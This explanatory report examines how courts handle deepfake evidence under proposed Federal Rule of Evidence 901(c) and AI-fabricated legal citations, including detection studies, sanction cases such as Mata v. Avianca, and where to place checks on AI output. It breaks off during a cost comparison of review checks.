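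Two details remain in dispute. The draft requires the challenger to give notice before trial unless the court orders otherwise, and Shapiro, for the Justice Department, predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from this requirement. The draft also covers only fakes made with generative AI. Capra defends this limit, arguing that other fakes are easier to detect and that a broader rule would unsettle the law on evidence such as social media posts. But an opponent may have good evidence that a video is fake without knowing what software produced it, and jurors are no better off if the forger used an ordinary editing program. A rule covering every allegedly fabricated recording, but not every forged document, would avoid most of the problems with the limit and most of the disruption Capra fears.

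### Can anyone see or hear a good fake?

In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 studies in which about 86,000 people tried to tell fakes from genuine items. They were right 55.5% of the time overall, 57% for video, 53% for images and 62% for audio. The overall figure is uncertain enough that people may have done no better than guessing. In a 2025 study of cloned voices by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. The cousin in the example would know the voice much better than these listeners did, but that doesn't help much if the clone is accurate.

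People would probably do worse today than these results suggest, since the fakes came from older programs. On the other hand, participants in such studies usually judge an item by itself, while a court also hears who made the recording and what else happened that day. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents a paper arguing that the evidence rules rest on the unstated premise that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. If that premise is false, it is false of judges too, and the draft rule gives them a higher standard to apply without making them better at detecting fakes.

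Detection programs do better than untrained people, but not well enough to settle a case. Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. Freely available detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than they had on older test sets. The best commercial programs were right about 78% of the time on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio, but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article on how judges can manage disputed material, calls making and detecting fakes a cat-and-mouse game, so any such figure soon goes out of date.

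A detector that is right 78% of the time can still mislead a court badly. Suppose it is equally accurate on fake and genuine videos, and 1 in 100 videos offered in court is fake. Among 10,000 videos, it would flag 78 of the 100 fakes and 2,178 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged videos would be fake. If other evidence had already made a particular video as likely to be fake as genuine, the same flag would raise the chance of a fake to 78%. A detector's result is therefore useful support for a challenge, but a judge shouldn't accept it as the only evidence. Showing the result to jurors is also risky, because in experiments by Matthew Groh and colleagues (2022), people who saw a detector's answer judged videos more accurately on average, but often less accurately when the detector was wrong.

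Brinsa reports that at the committee's October 2026 panel on deepfakes, Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not believe any future scientific method would detect AI images. Companies can add a watermark, a signal that marks an item as AI-made, but Anderson said each company has its own system, so nobody can check every item in the same way. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, said people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media.

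News reports such as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) focused on this warning. Both speakers have worked on content credentials, records attached to a file that show where it came from. Brinsa takes their assessment as honest but points out that it is a prediction. It also favours the remedy they have been building. Other panel members had less at stake, including Farid, who studies digital forensics at Dartmouth, V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University, James Horan of the standards institute NIST, a forensic expert witness and a specialist who supports federal defenders in litigation.

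Content credentials could help the party presenting a recording more than the party challenging it. Someone whose camera signs its files has a good answer to a false claim that a recording is fake, but a missing signature doesn't prove fakery, since the file may come from an older phone.

### Who can get the evidence that a recording is fake?

Shapiro asked the committee how an opponent could ever make the required first showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra conceded the difficulty, but said that the circumstances of a recording, such as the device it came from, may still reveal that it is fake. In a memo of 15 September 2026, which Brinsa describes, Capra proposed listing eight facts that could support a challenge. Some parties can obtain these facts much more easily than others can.

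| Fact that could support a challenge | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|
| Missing or odd metadata (a file's record of how and when a device made it) | Whoever has the original file |
| Inconsistent timestamps | Whoever has the original file |
| Unexplained edits or traces of compression | An expert, preferably with the original file |
| A copy offered without the original file | The opponent, at once |
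| Gaps in the record of who held the file | The proponent and anyone else who handled it |
| Glitches in the sound or its timing | Anyone who watches and listens closely |
| The proponent's known use of generative AI tools | The proponent, or an opponent who investigates |
| Independent evidence that contradicts the item | Often the opponent |

Brinsa observes that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the item. Most of the others depend on the file's history, which the proponent usually controls. Under the rule, the opponent would have to start with evidence that the other side often holds, much as subpostmasters had to point to faults in Horizon under English law when the Post Office and Fujitsu had the error log.

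The imbalance is smaller than it was in those cases. Parties to a US civil suit can demand the original file, and a federal criminal defendant can inspect recordings that prosecutors plan to use. But these rights don't help if the prosecutors have only a copy that an informant sent them, and a defendant without money for an expert can do little with the original. The draft would be fairer if it required the proponent to hand over the best available file, and an account of where it came from, before the judge decides whether the opponent has shown enough. That would burden the proponent far less than proving authenticity. It would also help the first step screen out weak challenges, since an opponent who has seen the file has less excuse for a vague accusation.

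The committee has not settled whether a sworn denial is enough. Furman suggested that a defendant might easily shift the burden by swearing that he is not the person in the government's video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the evidence sufficient. But judges ordinarily don't weigh a witness's credibility under that standard, so a detailed denial might well be enough. Accepting such denials would mean that the first step stops only defendants who are unwilling to lie under oath, but rejecting them may leave an innocent person who was home alone at the time of the supposed call with no way to challenge the recording.

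A reasonable answer would distinguish between kinds of denial. "That isn't me" could be true of a genuine video of somebody else, so it is weak evidence of fabrication. "I was in that room with her, and I never said those words" directly supports the claim that the video was fabricated, and the speaker could be prosecuted if the original turns up.

### Fifteen challenges and one indictment

The committee is waiting mainly because few courts seem to have faced the problem. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, along with those of two specialised courts, and 931 (45%) responded. Fifteen of them (1.6%) said that a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of the fifteen had seen it happen once.

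Among judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering one. A narrow majority of them also wanted the rules to address the problem. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes that the word "deepfake" alone will achieve nothing in most federal courtrooms. If so, judges would follow the first half of the draft even without a rule. They can't as easily adopt the second half, because the present rule requires them to admit anything that a reasonable jury could find genuine.

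The number of fakes could be higher or lower than the number of challenges the survey counted, because some challenged recordings may have been genuine and some fakes may have gone unnoticed. The survey also left out state courts, which hear most family disputes. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed of fabricated images.

One judge's answer shows how a fake can go uncounted. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, which became the basis for an indictment in federal court in Texas. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the public record. The fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used generative AI, and Brinsa found no sign in the public record that a forensic examination exposed the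 fabrication.

Draft Rule 901(c) wouldn't have prevented that indictment, even if the material was a deepfake. Grand juries decide on federal indictments, and the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly don't apply to them. The accused also has no lawyer there to object. Only the agents and prosecutors could have checked the material in time, by asking for the informant's device or looking for independent proof that the event took place. The case therefore gives little support to this rule, though it is good evidence that fabricated recordings can do serious harm.

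### The witness in Exhibit 6C

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in California, the plaintiffs represented themselves and submitted a video that supposedly showed a witness giving her account. Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm*, summarising an NBC News report, says that Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and repeated twitching. She could also compare the video with an authentic exhibit showing the same woman. Kolakowski concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected the use of AI but hadn't proved it, and she refused in November.

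If draft Rule 901(c) had applied, the defendants, as opponents of the video, would probably have satisfied the first step by pointing to the glitches and the contrast with the authentic exhibit, since a reasonable person could conclude from these that the video was AI-generated. The plaintiffs would then have had to show that the video was more likely than not genuine, most obviously by bringing the woman to court and asking whether she had recorded it. Without her testimony or similar proof, the judge would have excluded the video. The complaint that the judge had not proved the use of AI would have failed, because the rule would not have required her to prove it.

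Throwing out a case needs stronger proof than excluding a video. A party may be unable to show that a recording is genuine because a phone broke or a witness moved away. The judge then has good reason to keep the recording from a jury, but should not treat the party as a fraud on that basis. Before punishing someone for a deepfake, a judge should be persuaded that the recording is fake and that the party knew it was.

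The case also exposes a gap in the draft, which begins when "a party challenges" an item. In *Mendones* the judge noticed the problem. A judge can ask questions uninvited, but the draft doesn't say whether a judge's own doubts, without evidence from the opponent, are enough to shift the burden. Judges also won't often have a clue like the woman's twitching, which a better program would have avoided.

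### Other ways to divide the work

Rebecca Delfino, a law professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, wanted the judge alone to decide whether a recording is authentic. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, proposed weighing a disputed item's value against its dangers. A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to check evidence before they offer it.

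| Approach | What the opponent must show | What the proponent must do | Who finally decides authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present federal rule | Nothing | Show that a reasonable jury could find the item genuine | Jury |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | A reasonable person could find fabrication with generative AI | Persuade the judge that the item is probably genuine | Jury |
| Grimm and Grossman | A jury could reasonably find fabrication or alteration with AI | Show that the item's value outweighs its prejudicial effect | Jury |
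| Delfino's original plan | Nothing | Satisfy the judge that the item is genuine | Judge |
| Louisiana's law | Nothing | Take reasonable care to verify the item before offering it | Jury, as before |

Under Delfino's original proposal, once a judge had found an item authentic, the judge would tell jurors to accept it as authentic, because, she argues, jurors can't detect deepfakes. This would stop a lawyer from planting groundless doubts about a genuine video, but if the judge mistook a fake for a genuine recording, jurors would have to accept the mistake. Judges haven't been shown to be good at spotting fakes, and the jury might later hear something, such as a witness's slip under cross-examination, that shows the judge was wrong. In a criminal trial, the instruction would also prevent the jury from deciding a question that might determine guilt. Delfino told Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And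 See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that the committee had dismissed the plan "out of hand". In a revised proposal to the committee, Delfino (2025) sought to balance rigorous authentication against the burdens on litigants. The committee's draft keeps the strongest part of her argument, that judges should be more demanding, but still lets jurors decide for themselves whether an item is authentic.

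The first step in Grimm and Grossman's proposal is nearly the same as the committee's. NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025) gives the wording of the next step, under which the item is admissible only if the proponent shows that its "probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect" on the challenger. Rule 403 usually favours letting the jury hear the evidence, and this test reverses that. EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* reports that Capra disliked the proposal.

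The test is hard to apply to the recordings that matter most. A clear video of the defendant firing a gun is extremely valuable if genuine and extremely harmful if fake, so the balance depends almost entirely on how likely it is to be genuine. The committee's draft addresses that likelihood directly. One advantage of weighing value against harm is that a judge could exclude a video that is only 60% likely to be genuine if it would add little to the other evidence but inflame the jury, though the judge could probably do that under Rule 403 anyway.

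Louisiana's law requires a check earlier than any of these rules. Lawyers there must use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it, and a lawyer who should have known that an item was false or artificially manipulated breaches this duty by offering it without disclosing that. The proponent's lawyer can ask the client who made the recording, on what device, and where the original is, while an opponent may need months to get the same answers. But the duty relies on a lawyer who would often rather not know, and it doesn't bind people who represent themselves, as the plaintiffs in *Mendones* did. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports no confirmed case of a lawyer knowingly submitting AI-generated evidence, so the law will do most good if it stops lawyers from passing on their clients' fakes. It would work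 well alongside draft Rule 901(c), since the lawyer's enquiries would produce the recording's history, which a judge needs at the second step.

Supporters of the present rule say that courts have long dealt with forgeries. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that judges already have sufficient tools, and still thinks so, according to Starling Lab (2026). Some committee members agreed, adding that knowingly offering a deepfake as evidence is a crime.

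A recent Iowa case supports them. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda* (2026), in which a woman received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that had recorded it. The defendant's lawyer cited well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld its admission.

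Draft Rule 901(c) would have led to the same result, because the challenge would have failed at the first step. Suppose instead that a friend of the defendant had sworn that the two of them were in another city that night. Under the present rule, the woman's testimony would still be enough to let the jury see the video. Under the draft, the prosecutors would have to prove that the video was probably genuine without the device or any digital history, and a forger with photographs of the room and the tattoo could have copied the details she recognised. The judge might still believe her, but the stricter test would sometimes exclude a genuine recording of a serious crime, and its supporters should count that as a drawback.

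### When someone calls a genuine recording fake

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that people who want to deny something real gain from deepfakes. Their denials become more believable as the public learns more about fakes. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a California suit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers questioned whether recorded statements by Elon Musk about self-driving cars were authentic, arguing that he is a frequent target of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and provisionally ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about what he had said. Questioning him was an easy and sensible check, because the person in a recording usually knows whether the event happened.

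Police recordings are another likely target. Farid told Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) that lawyers could falsely claim that someone had tampered with an officer's body-camera footage, and that this might gain acceptance where people distrust the police. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), a Canadian court rejected unsupported claims of this kind. Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the council's new guidance tells judges to decide such a claim on the rest of the evidence. They should not accept it merely because the technology exists, or dismiss it without consideration.

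It isn't clear how well these denials work. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned of a politician's scandal and then of the politician's claim that the story was false. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but made little difference when they had seen it on video. That is mildly reassuring for courts, but the experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, and jurors are easier to unsettle than voters because they must be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

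The committee replies that judges can already stop groundless claims. A party who wants to show jurors how easy it is to make fakes in general has to connect the demonstration to the item in dispute, or the judge can exclude it under Rule 403. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeal court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how to fake a text message because nothing linked it to the messages in the case. Judges can also control what lawyers say. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York set aside a judgment in the defendant's favour because defence counsel had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

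This answers lawyers who exploit the public's doubts, but it can't remove doubts that jurors bring with them. A juror who believes that 1 in 20 recordings like the one in court is fake, and who has no other evidence of guilt, has a 5% doubt that many people would call reasonable. Telling that juror that the judge found the recording probably genuine would not help much, because the juror has to apply a higher standard. A prosecutor would do better to find the phone that made the recording, footage from a second camera, or somebody who was there.

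## Why did fabricated citations get past lawyers, opponents and judges?

Anyone with an internet connection can check whether a court case exists, so an invented case is much easier to catch than a good deepfake. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and AI tools sometimes invent a decision or put invented words into a real one. Before a judge relies on a citation, it normally passes through several people who could look it up: whoever drafted the document, the lawyer who signs it, opposing counsel and a law clerk (a lawyer who helps a judge with research and drafting). *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free page that finds a case from its citation, and a bulk version that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million real ones. Because checking is this easy, most failures must come from people not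 doing it.

### More than 2,000 cases, but no error rate

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about filings that contained AI fabrications. He had 149 by June and 690 by December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 by late November 2026.

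Most of the people who filed these documents had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in the database on 12 October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database includes a case only if a court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference, so it omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge spotted but ignored. Some entries record only a warning. Nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI in the same period, so we can't tell from the total how often AI drafting goes wrong. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

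The database also has no column for who noticed the error. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing counsel often catch the fakes and judges sometimes do. Even exact counts of each group's catches would be weak evidence of how good each is at checking, because they would leave out the fakes that both missed.

### Why a lawyer signs without looking

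Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Judges can also use the rule to punish people who represent themselves (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025).

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline, one lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and another signed the filing without checking it. The filing cited at least six cases that did not exist, according to Charlotin's entry on the case. The researcher's only check was to ask ChatGPT whether a case was real. Opposing counsel couldn't find the cases and said so. The two lawyers stood by them, and when the court asked for copies, they submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their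 firm $5,000, partly for the original failure and partly for defending the fakes.

The signing lawyer is the cheapest person to make the check, since a fake that stops there costs nobody else anything. But the lawyer's own sums may not favour it. Let p be the chance, in the lawyer's opinion, that a brief contains a fake, d the chance that someone will notice it, F the cost to the lawyer if they do, and c the cost of checking. Checking saves the lawyer money if

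pdF > c.

Suppose that looking up 20 citations takes $100 worth of a lawyer's time and that somebody notices half of all fakes. Vaquill found 158 US entries in which lawyers had to pay money, and the median amount was $3,000. With a $3,000 penalty, a lawyer who puts the chance of a fake below 6.7% saves money on average by not looking. With a $10,000 penalty, the threshold would be 2%. Damage to a lawyer's reputation may well be worse than the fine, but a lawyer who thinks there is no chance of a fake won't check, whatever the penalty.

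Many lawyers have probably set p much too low. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. Early models invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations, the best model from mid-2024 did so for 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, for 6.57%. If errors are independent and r is the share of bad citations, the chance that a brief with 20 of them contains at least one is

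1 − (1 − r)^20,

which is 22% for the mid-2024 model and 74% for GPT-5.1. Today's models may do better. However, Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so there is more to check. Paying for a specialist product doesn't remove the risk either. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries.

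People without a lawyer have no second person to sign the document. Many don't know that AI invents cases, and most can't afford a commercial database. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal that expected a self-represented party to do "a simple search on CanLII", a free and nearly complete collection of Canadian judgments. The United States has no free collection as complete, so someone who can't find a case there may not know whether it is fabricated or just missing from the free sources.

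### Why an opponent leaves a fake alone

In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), an employment dispute before the California Court of Appeal, opposing counsel didn't notice that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the plaintiff's opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, so looking up their names would have exposed only a few of the fabrications. Searching each opinion for the quoted words would have exposed the rest almost as quickly. One case that the brief quoted on summary judgment doesn't mention summary judgment.

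According to Mixon, in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, the plaintiff's lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. He had not read the cases it cited, and he told the court he hadn't known that AI could invent legal authority. The judges found the fabrications themselves and fined him $10,000.

The defendants then asked for all their legal fees. The court refused because their lawyers had not alerted it to the fabrications, and seem to have learned of them only when the court ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to explain himself. They had also not said how much their fees were. The defendants recovered only the ordinary costs of the appeal.

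Opposing lawyers are supposed to expose each other's errors, and the defendants' lawyers could have done so here at almost no cost, but they had less reason to than it might seem. Their clients had already won in the trial court, and the lawyers could answer the appeal on its merits without showing that the quotations were false. Checking would have added to their clients' bill and probably not changed the result. Opponents may therefore be least likely to check the worst briefs, because those are easy to beat anyway.

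Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, says in ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* that lawyers may once have double-checked only the citations that looked odd. That habit would miss most AI fabrications, which usually look normal. A Minnesota court complained in November 2025 that it should not be "the last line of defense" against fictional cases, and said lawyers must do a basic check of the other side's citations.

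The same article describes a California dispute over a pet dog in which everyone relied on someone else. A woman's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter refusing her former partner shared custody. His lawyer answered the letter without questioning them, and later drafted a proposed court order that cited both as real, which the trial judge adopted. The man appealed. In March 2026, the appeal court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on fake cases, but held that the man had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had written the order.

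Wilkinson calls it a slippery slope to punish lawyers whose own filings are accurate. He has a point, since fining the opponent would make one side pay for the other's carelessness. Refusing to award fees, as in *Noland*, is milder. It gives lawyers a reason to check even when they expect to win, and leaves the main penalty with the person who filed the fake citations. The dog case is different because the man's lawyer did give the judge fake citations, though her client lost the argument.

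### When the error comes from the judge's own office

A court has no stake in either side's argument, but fabricated citations that reach it can take up much of its time. Confirming that a case exists takes a moment, but establishing that one doesn't may require searching several databases. The judges in *Noland* said they had spent excessive time on an otherwise simple appeal. This extra work makes other litigants wait longer, and taxpayers pay for it.

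In 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities suit against CorMedix. Senator Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote that the opinion attributed quotations to decisions that didn't contain them and misstated the outcomes of some cited cases. Neals (2025) explained that a law student intern had used ChatGPT, against his rules and the law school's.

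Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, to draft the order, according to Wingate (2025). Most of the errors concerned the case itself. In a second letter, Senator Grassley wrote that the order named parties who were not involved, misquoted a law and included statements from four people who appeared nowhere in the case.

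Both judges said that every draft normally goes through several reviews, including a software check of the citations, but that these two drafts had skipped them. If so, automation bias and diffusion of responsibility can't explain the missed errors, because nobody reviewed the drafts. The failure was that someone could publish a draft without review. In their letters, neither judge explained how that happened.

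The defendants caught the errors in both cases. Wingate replaced his order within three days, but the CorMedix opinion stood for 22 days before defence lawyers wrote to Neals. A false citation in a judge's order is dangerous because other lawyers may cite the order. Parties have a strong motive to read a ruling that goes against them, so in practice they serve as a last check on the judge.

### Bigger penalties

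The fines in *Mata* and *Noland* were small for a law firm. Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama imposed harsher sanctions in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). Three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow had put their names to two motions containing five citations that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had added the citations while reviewing a colleague's draft, so the errors entered during a review that should have removed them. The other side reported them eight days after the first motion.

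Manasco removed the three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. According to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, she wrote that fabrication demands "substantially greater accountability" than the usual reprimands and modest fines. She did not sanction the firm. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that the firm already had AI policies and had warned its lawyers repeatedly. Those policies evidently did not get anyone to open the cases before filing. A firm could require someone who didn't make the last edit to open the cited cases after that edit.

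Punishment remains uneven. Vaquill counted professional sanctions in only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, but the largest payment was about $110,000. New York judges have not imposed big fines on people without lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). In a federal appeal described in UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, a dissenting judge wanted to sanction a lawyer for "an astonishing number" of wrong or invented citations, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to be careful.

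Courts tend to reward honesty once a fake citation comes to light. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline for the penalty, while delay, concealment and blaming others often affect it. This is sensible, because a lawyer who expects the same punishment either way has little reason to confess, and a confession saves others the work of proving the fabrication. But the incentive doesn't always work. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the opponent exposed six fake cases, and the lawyer's later filings brought the total to 23.

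### Promises to check

Some courts require the signer of a filing to certify that the authorities it cites are real. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's court rules now require this. Demir notes similar proposals in Texas and California. The federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered and rejected a certification rule. The appeal court for the western states required one firm it had sanctioned to provide certifications for two years. Federal judges in Alexandria, Virginia, plan no special orders on AI, according to Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*, but have warned lawyers to expect sanctions for citing cases that don't exist.

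A certification adds little to the duty under Rule 11. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes a 2026 appeal ruling that lawyers must verify their citations whatever tools they use. But a certification might remind people to check at the right moment, including those who have never heard of Rule 11. It would probably work better if signers had to say that they had opened every cited case, since a person can sincerely believe a citation is accurate without having looked it up.

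Disclosure orders, which require people to say whether they used AI, are less promising. They could help clerks decide which filings to check first, but only while some filings involve no AI. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law students and graduates in summer jobs at firms had used AI at work. If nearly everybody discloses AI use, the clerk learns almost nothing. Careless filers may also be the least likely to disclose it.

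### Software that looks up every citation

A court could instead run each filing through a citation database when it arrives. This check doesn't depend on anyone's motive or memory, but it would also flag genuine cases that the database lacks. If 1% of citations are invented and the database is missing 5% of the real ones, the software would flag 10 fakes and about 50 genuine cases in every 1,000 citations, so five out of six flags would be wrong. Automatically rejecting flagged filings would therefore block many sound ones. The court could avoid this, with little downside, by sending the list back and asking the filer to supply the missing cases.

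Asking for copies of cited cases may not expose a fabrication, since the lawyers in *Mata* submitted copies that ChatGPT had written. The filer should have to say where an independent reader can find the case.

AI agents that can search legal databases catch more kinds of error. Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in excerpts from real briefs and tested several models. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

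| Error | What a person would do to find it | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Look up the citation | Over 80% |
| The citation belongs to another case | Look it up and compare the names | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | Open the page, often in a paid database | 53% |
| The quotation is altered | Search the opinion for the words | 95% |
| The case doesn't support the point | Read the case | 83% |

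Only 41% of the passages the agent flagged contained planted errors. The proportion of false alarms would probably be higher among ordinary filings, because about a quarter of the citations in the full test set contained errors. A newer system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, was correct in 76% of its flags but found only 63% of the errors.

The last row of the table matters most as outright inventions become rarer. Demir reports that in 933 of 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database, someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. To test whether models can recognise this problem, Demir asked them to pick from a list what a cited case had decided, and sometimes removed the right answer. When it was missing, six language models chose a wrong answer 38% to 86% of the time instead of saying that none was right. The most cautious of four "decision models", which give a probability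 for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong answer 30% of the time, but also rejected 26% of the lists that did contain the right one. Those error rates might be acceptable for software that tells a lawyer which cases to read, but not for software that rejects filings.

### Rules for judges' staff

The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 recommends that judges and their staff independently verify everything AI produces. Neals has put in writing his ban on using AI for research and drafting. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors think courts would gain more by embracing the technology. A ban is also hard to enforce. The intern used AI despite an existing ban, and Neals accepts that staff can't avoid the AI now in ordinary research tools.

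Wingate's remedy is better suited to what went wrong. A second clerk must independently review every draft before it reaches him, and staff must print the cited cases and attach them to the final draft. These steps would catch an invented case whether a person or an AI made it up. The remedy still needs a rule that nobody can publish an order until the judge has approved the final version, because his chambers already had a review process, and the draft bypassed it.

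### Has anything worked?

Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

The fall may be smaller than it looks. Charlotin's total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November. That is more than all the cases he had for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. Judges may also have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them, and misused real cases are harder to notice than invented ones.

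There is no good evidence that sanctions, certifications or disclosure orders caused any of the fall. Cases involving US lawyers multiplied in the two years after *Mata*, but so did the use of AI, so the increase doesn't show that sanctions fail. There also seems to be no published trial of automatic checks at filing or of the new rules in judges' chambers. The Administrative Office said in October 2025 that it did not systematically track court action over AI in filings. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal to make courts report AI-related sanctions to the Office, but this would still count only the fakes that somebody caught.

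A court could measure how often filings contain invented cases by looking up every citation in a random sample. If 5% of 1,000 briefs contained an invented case before a new rule and 2.5% of another 1,000 did afterwards, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the drop. To separate the rule's effect from the effect of better AI, the court could introduce the rule first for a randomly chosen half of its judges and compare the briefs each half received.

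## Where should checks on AI outputs sit outside the courtroom?

Most AI outputs never reach a court. A benefits office that drafts its decisions with AI, or a company whose AI agents write its software, has to design its own sequence of checks. It can copy some of what courts do, but it differs from a court in several ways that affect where the checks belong.

### What doesn't carry over from courts

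At a trial, the defence gains by exposing a false face match, but for many AI outputs nobody gains by exposing an error. When a benefits office uses AI to assess claims, someone wrongly refused may appeal, but someone overpaid has little reason to complain. An office that learned of its mistakes only through appeals would conclude that it was too strict, even if most of its mistakes were overpayments. It has to pay someone to look for the mistakes that nobody appeals.

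The volume is also far higher than in a court. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that reviews up to 25,000 code changes a day. At ten minutes per change, the same work would take about 520 people working full time. Unlike a court, which gives every disputed item some human attention, an organisation with this much output has to decide which items get any.

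The checker may be another AI model. Fines and public embarrassment give lawyers a reason to be careful, but they don't deter a model. However, an organisation can test a model much more thoroughly than a court can test a juror. It can run the model on 10,000 old cases with known answers, change the instructions and run it again the next day.

Many errors outside court are reversible. A judge has to screen a match before the jury hears it, because jurors can't forget a false one. A software company can often undo a bad change within minutes, so it can reasonably run some checks after release. Meta, for example, releases some changes before a person reviews them. This works only if someone notices the error before it does lasting harm. A benefits office that wrongly stops a family's payments can repay the money, but the family may already have lost their flat.

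### Which check should run first?

Suppose a draft decision has to pass three checks, and failing any of them sends it back and ends the review.

| Check | Cost per draft | Share of drafts it stops | Cost divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software looks for missing fields | £1 | 2% | £50 |
| Software compares the draft with tax records | £2 | 20% | £10 |
| Specialist reads the draft | £40 | 25% | £160 |

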